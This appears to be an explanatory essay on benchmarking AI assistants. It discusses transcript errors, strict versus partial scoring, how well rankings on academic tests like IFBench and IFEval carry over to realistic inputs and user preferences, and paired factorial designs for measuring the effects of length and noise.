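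Correction can still be worthwhile when a transcript is poor. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), GPT-5.1 improved 54.9% of sentences in one set of Frisian recordings and made 7.5% worse. A fair test therefore needs both transcripts in which "Austin" is wrong and similar ones in which it is right and the model should leave it alone.

A model can't flag an error it has no reason to suspect. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice-based memory assistant, points out that a sentence can read fluently even with a wrong word in it, and that citing the stored record doesn't reveal the mistake because the record contains it too. The assistant therefore keeps the original passage next to the summary so that a user who remembers the conversation can check it. A rubric item can similarly reward an answer for quoting the line it relies on.

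The reference may contain errors as well. Harrington and colleagues made their reference transcripts by correcting a speech recogniser's output, and they needed several drafts because they missed several errors in the first rounds. If the reference still has "Austin" where the speaker said "Boston", a model that correctly works out "Boston" will lose the point. Checking every word several times takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with the words that matter most. *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)* (2025) uses a scale on which a transcript gets the top mark only if all names, nouns, numbers and abbreviations are right.

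### Strict and partial credit

Strict scoring, such as a task-level pass rate, gives credit only to answers that meet every rubric item. It can rank models differently from partial credit, which measures the share of items met. In Audio MultiChallenge, when both models replied in text, Gemma 3n E4B passed 15.5% of conversations and GPT-4o Mini Audio Preview passed 14.8%. But GPT-4o Mini met 57.0% of the rubric items in an average conversation, and Gemma met 43.1%. Strict scoring hides this difference because it treats an answer that misses one item the same as an answer that misses all of them.

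Partial credit may favour long answers. Most rubric items reward an answer for including something, so an answer that mentions more has more chances to meet them. Gosai and colleagues tried to prevent this with items that penalise unwanted content, but models with longer answers still met more items, and the relationship was strong and roughly linear.

This doesn't prove that length itself raised the scores, because better models may also write more. The researchers read answers from the Gemini models, which scored highest, and found no evidence that wordiness was the main reason for their high scores. A more direct test would have the same model answer each question at two lengths.

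Strict scoring limits the advantage of long answers only if some items penalise unnecessary material. If every item requires something to be included, a long answer that covers everything passes under both methods. A simple safeguard is to limit the length or number of bullets and check the limit with a program.

Neither method weights mistakes by how serious they are. In Ruth's list of action items, a wrong deadline does more harm than an eleventh bullet, which she can easily delete. A benchmark could require the owners and deadlines to be right and give partial credit for the rest.

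## Whether academic scores predict results on realistic inputs

Suppose Ruth is choosing an assistant for the clinic, and model A scores 90% on a public test while model B scores 80%. She wants to know whether A will also do better than B on her transcripts (ranking) and whether it will get about nine in ten of her requests right (level). A public test can predict the ranking without predicting the level. If every model's score halved on real transcripts, A would still beat B, but it would get only 45% of her requests right, and Ruth would have to do much more checking than she expected from the public score.

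### Measuring agreement between rankings

Researchers usually measure agreement between two rankings with one of two statistics. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between model $i$'s positions in the two rankings. For $n$ models without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's rank correlation looks at every pair of models. If both rankings put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, it is

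$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations both equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and are near 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's is usually closer to 0 on the same data, so comparing one study's Kendall figure with another's Spearman figure is misleading.

### ComplexIF and IFBench

Xu and colleagues ran seven open models on IFBench and the program-scored tasks of ComplexIF, with reasoning off. The table shows strict task-level pass rates, with each model's rank in brackets.

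| Model | IFBench | ComplexIF | ComplexIF as a share of IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.0% (1) | 27.5% (2) | 54% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.0% (2) | 22.2% (4) | 50% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 43.3% (3) | 28.8% (1) | 67% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 37.0% (4) | 23.5% (3) | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 36.7% (5) | 20.1% (5) | 55% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 34.7% (6) | 15.8% (6) | 46% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28.3% (7) | 14.8% (7) | 52% |

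The squared differences in rank add up to 10, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 60/336, or 0.82. Three of the 21 pairs of models change order, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.71. A random ordering of seven models would match this closely about 1.5% of the time.

The ranking may carry over even better than the correlation of 0.82 indicates. IFBench has 300 prompts, so each score has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, and the models that change places have overlapping ranges. The correlation is between 0.93 and 0.96 with IFBench's other three scores, which use the loose check, count single constraints, or both. But all seven models come from two families, and ComplexIF takes its constraints from IFBench, so some agreement is expected.

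Absolute scores do not carry over from IFBench to ComplexIF. The seven models averaged 39.3% on IFBench and 21.8% on ComplexIF. They averaged 29.8% on ComplexIF tasks with a single constraint, so tasks with two or three constraints account for about eight points of the 17.5-point drop. The other 9.5 points could come from the conversations, the different tasks or the different mix of constraints. Halving a model's IFBench score gives at best a rough estimate of its ComplexIF score. For Qwen3.6 27B, that estimate would be 22%, which is seven points too low. Neither test includes a long transcript or a damaged document, so this compares two fairly clean tests.

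### Voice assistants and users' preferences

In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on 20 speech datasets with a ranking based on users' votes. They paid 484 participants to speak to a voice assistant about anything they liked. Each participant saw written answers from two unnamed systems and chose the better one, or neither. The ranking came from 7,500 such votes on six systems.

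No single dataset predicted the votes well. The highest Spearman correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.82 for ComplexIF, and the highest Kendall correlation was 0.33. A statistical model that combined the datasets explained about 30% of the variation in preferences. Only two datasets had a clearly positive link with the votes. One tests spoken question answering. The other asks for the speaker's age, but every system did worse than random guessing on it, so the link probably doesn't reflect a useful skill.

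The voice study got a different result from ComplexIF mainly because it used scores for skills such as detecting sarcasm or recognising an accent to predict which answer a person would like. IFBench and ComplexIF, by contrast, both measure whether an answer meets constraints of the same types. In a sample of 100 of the voice study's recordings, half the requests were simply for information. Of 100 sampled explanations for votes, 31% mentioned the level of detail, 24% helpfulness and 11% accuracy. The most popular system, a pipeline of Whisper and a small Llama model, did not come first on any of the 14 kinds of speech task.

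Preferences are sometimes easier to predict. Li and colleagues cite correlations above 0.8 between scores on popular text benchmarks and votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. The difficulty with speech may therefore come as much from the choice of datasets as from the use of votes.

The small number of systems also limits the result. A Kendall correlation of 0.33 among six systems means that the two rankings put ten pairs in the same order and five in the opposite order. A random order would do at least as well about 23% of the time. But six systems are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The researchers chose the six strongest systems they tested, which makes the order harder to predict because the differences are smaller.

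### Other comparisons with users' judgements

A follow-up study found a closer match. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) had 776 people talk to one of seven voice systems for ten minutes. Some chatted freely, while others had a goal such as booking a flight. The average score on 40 benchmark tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with overall satisfaction. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of the scores themselves, is about 0.81 when calculated from the published scores.

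An average over 40 tasks chosen for their relevance to conversation is likely to predict satisfaction better than any one dataset. The range of models also strengthened the correlation. Without the weakest system, which came last on both measures, the Pearson correlation falls to 0.72. GPT-4o Audio Preview and Qwen3-Omni both scored 0.575 on the benchmarks, but users rated them 4.98 and 4.21 out of 6. Dissatisfied users complained far more often about robotic speech than about being misheard.

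Gan and colleagues also trained a formula to predict satisfaction from 100 selected benchmark items, and reported a correlation of 0.98. That figure is too optimistic for new models because they held out one system in each test but calculated the correlation over all seven, including the six they had used to fit the formula.

Results for text models are similarly mixed. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, found that most of 160 standard benchmarks correlated strongly with human preferences. But they tested only four Llama 2 models, which differed mainly in size, so the correlations may simply reflect larger models doing better on nearly everything. Even so, most benchmarks did not predict preferences on "language assistance", a category that includes requests such as making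 a sentence friendlier. Such requests resemble Ruth's follow-ups more than factual questions do.

*TRUEBench* (2025), a test of workplace assistants, covers more models. In comparisons of 24 or 31 models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with Chatbot Arena's and more than 0.9 with those of GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two difficult exam-style tests. A benchmark built around office work can therefore produce a ranking closer to an exam's than to one based on user votes, possibly just because capable models do well on both kinds of test, while votes also depend on style.

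An average over users may not match any one user's preferences either. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 active Chatbot Arena users. These rankings' average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.04 by one standard method and 0.43 by another. A gap this large suggests that individual rankings are hard to estimate, so some of the apparent disagreement between users could be noise. For Ruth, a few dozen of her own past requests may be a better guide than either kind of ranking.

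### When the level carries over but the ranking doesn't

Models scored about half as high on ComplexIF as on IFBench, but their ranking was roughly the same. When a test's scores are close together, the ranking can change even if the scores barely do. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven systems through both the API, the connection that developers and most benchmarks use, and the ordinary chat window of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They started a new chat for each question, turned off memory, and submitted both versions within seconds of each other.

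Across nine benchmarks, scores were only 3.4 percentage points lower in the chat window on average, but the mean Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.52. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, a knowledge test on which all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. A change of a few points can reorder systems that are almost tied, but not systems 20 points apart.

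The average change was small, but some individual changes were large. On WinoGrande, a test of pronoun understanding, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the chat window than through the API. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 92.4% to 87.3% through the API but lost 88.3% to 89.0% in the chat window. Wang and colleagues could not verify that each pair used exactly the same model, so some of the differences may come from the model itself. Ruth uses a chat window, so the differences matter more to her than their cause. The leading models' IFEval scores are now as tightly clustered as the MMLU scores in this study, so their order on IFEval is probably a poor predictor of their order elsewhere.

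### IFEval++

A model can also lose its place when the prompts change only slightly. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, expanded each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten related ones. One original asks for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words. Besides the original, each group has three prompts of each of these kinds:

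- Rewording: the same request in different words.
- An added constraint: for example, the user also wants plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The verifier still checks only the original constraint.
- A changed requirement: for example, "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400 words". If the constraint has nothing to adjust, the task changes instead.

A model gets credit for a group only if it passes all ten prompts. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts and 78.4% of the groups, the best result among 46 models. Rewording usually lowered scores the least. Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th on the original prompts to 7th on the groups among the 26 open models, although many of the scores around it were close. For instance, it scored 84.3% on the original prompts, below Qwen3-8B's 87.6%, but 61.6% on the groups, above Qwen3-8B's 58.8%.

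If GPT-5 passed each prompt 95.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 66% of the groups. The fall from 95.9% to 78.4% therefore doesn't mean that a slight change makes GPT-5 17.5 points less accurate on a single prompt. To separate the effect of scoring whole groups from the effect of changing the prompts, Dong and colleagues also gave four models the original prompt ten times.

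| Model | Original prompt, once | Original prompt, all ten attempts | All ten related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Repetition alone accounts for more than half of the loss for all three Qwen models, though only slightly more than half for the weakest, and for about a third for Llama. These shares are approximate because the researchers allowed more randomness in the repeated attempts than in the related prompts. Some of the changed prompts are also harder, since writing "around 450 words" takes more control than exceeding 400. Still, Llama's pass rate was 14.6 points lower on groups of related prompts than on groups of repeated ones, so an IFEval score overstates how consistently Llama handles similar requests.

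### Four versions of each task

None of these comparisons shows why scores fall on realistic inputs, because the realistic test usually differs from the academic one in several ways at once. A better method is to run the same tasks in four versions. For Ruth's action items, the experimenter would prepare:

1. Short and clean: a corrected transcript of only the passages that bear on the list.
2. Long and clean: the same passages in the full corrected transcript, including the ten minutes about parking.
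3. Short and noisy: the passages from the first version, with a speech recogniser's errors.
4. Long and noisy: the full transcript with a speech recogniser's errors.

The request, the constraints and the scoring stay the same. The relevant passages must also contain the same errors in both noisy versions. Otherwise, the effect of a misheard date in only one of them could be mistaken for an effect of length.

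Suppose a model gets these invented pass rates:

| | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 74% |
| Long | 70% | 55% |

Length alone costs 10 points (80 − 70) and noise alone costs 6 (80 − 74). If the two simply added up, the model would score 64% on the long, noisy version. It scores 55%, so the combination costs another 9 points. Statisticians call this extra loss an interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = p_{\text{long, clean}} + p_{\text{short, noisy}} - p_{\text{short, clean}} - p_{\text{long, noisy}} = 70 + 74 - 80 - 55 = 9$$

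One possible cause is that the model can use a nearby line to correct a misheard name in a short text but misses the helpful line in a long one. The interaction between length and noise also affects what is worth fixing, since a perfect transcript would raise this model's score by 6 points on short inputs but 15 on long ones. Most studies test length only on clean text and noise only on short text, so they would not show this difference.

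### Why paired tasks give a tighter interval

Using the same tasks in every version also makes the result more precise. Suppose the experimenter has 200 tasks and compares only the short, clean version with the long, clean one:

| | Long version passes | Long version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Short version passes | 132 | 28 |
| Short version fails | 8 | 32 |

The model passes 160 short versions and 140 long ones, or 80% and 70%. If these results came from two separate sets of 200 tasks, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be

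$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 8.4 \text{ points}$$

One set might happen to contain harder tasks, and the margin has to allow for that. With paired tasks, the 164 tasks that have the same result in both versions contribute nothing to the difference. Only the 28 losses and eight gains count. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains among $n$ tasks, the margin is

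$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1.96}{200}\sqrt{36 - 2} \approx 5.7 \text{ points}$$

The estimated loss is 10 points either way, but using the same tasks in both versions narrows the interval from 1.6–18.4 to 4.3–15.7. Separate sets would need about 435 tasks each to produce an interval this narrow. The advantage depends on the model mostly passing and failing the same tasks in both versions, which is likely when some tasks are much harder than others.

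Pairing is even more useful for estimating the interaction, because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four pass rates. With 200 different tasks in each version, the margin would be about 12.5 points, too wide to distinguish a 9-point interaction from zero. If pairing reduced the variance by the same factor as before, the margin would be about 8.5 points, just narrow enough to do so.

Since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the experimenter should run every version several times and average the runs for each task, though extra runs do not replace extra tasks. Wang and colleagues took this approach when they compared how consistently models answered through the API and in the chat window, running each question five times in both settings. They then repeatedly drew random samples of questions, using the same sample for both settings. Consistency was 2.1 points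 lower in the chat window, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 2.4.

### The case for clean tests

Clean academic tests are useful even when their scores don't match results in everyday use. Their most obvious advantage is cost, since a developer can afford to run a verifier on every new version of a model. Realistic inputs are more expensive to process, even without human raters. Gan and colleagues spent $2,400 on API fees and used about 1,520 hours of GPU time to run 18 audio models on their benchmarks.

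Verifiers are also exact and repeatable. If a model's score on a fixed set of prompts drops after an update, the developer can rerun them and find the answers that changed. With live users, a drop might come from different people asking different questions.

Finally, clean tests help isolate causes. In the invented example, the model fails 20% of the tasks even when the text is short and correct. Better microphones or shorter transcripts wouldn't fix those failures, and without the clean version the experimenter might blame them on the transcript.
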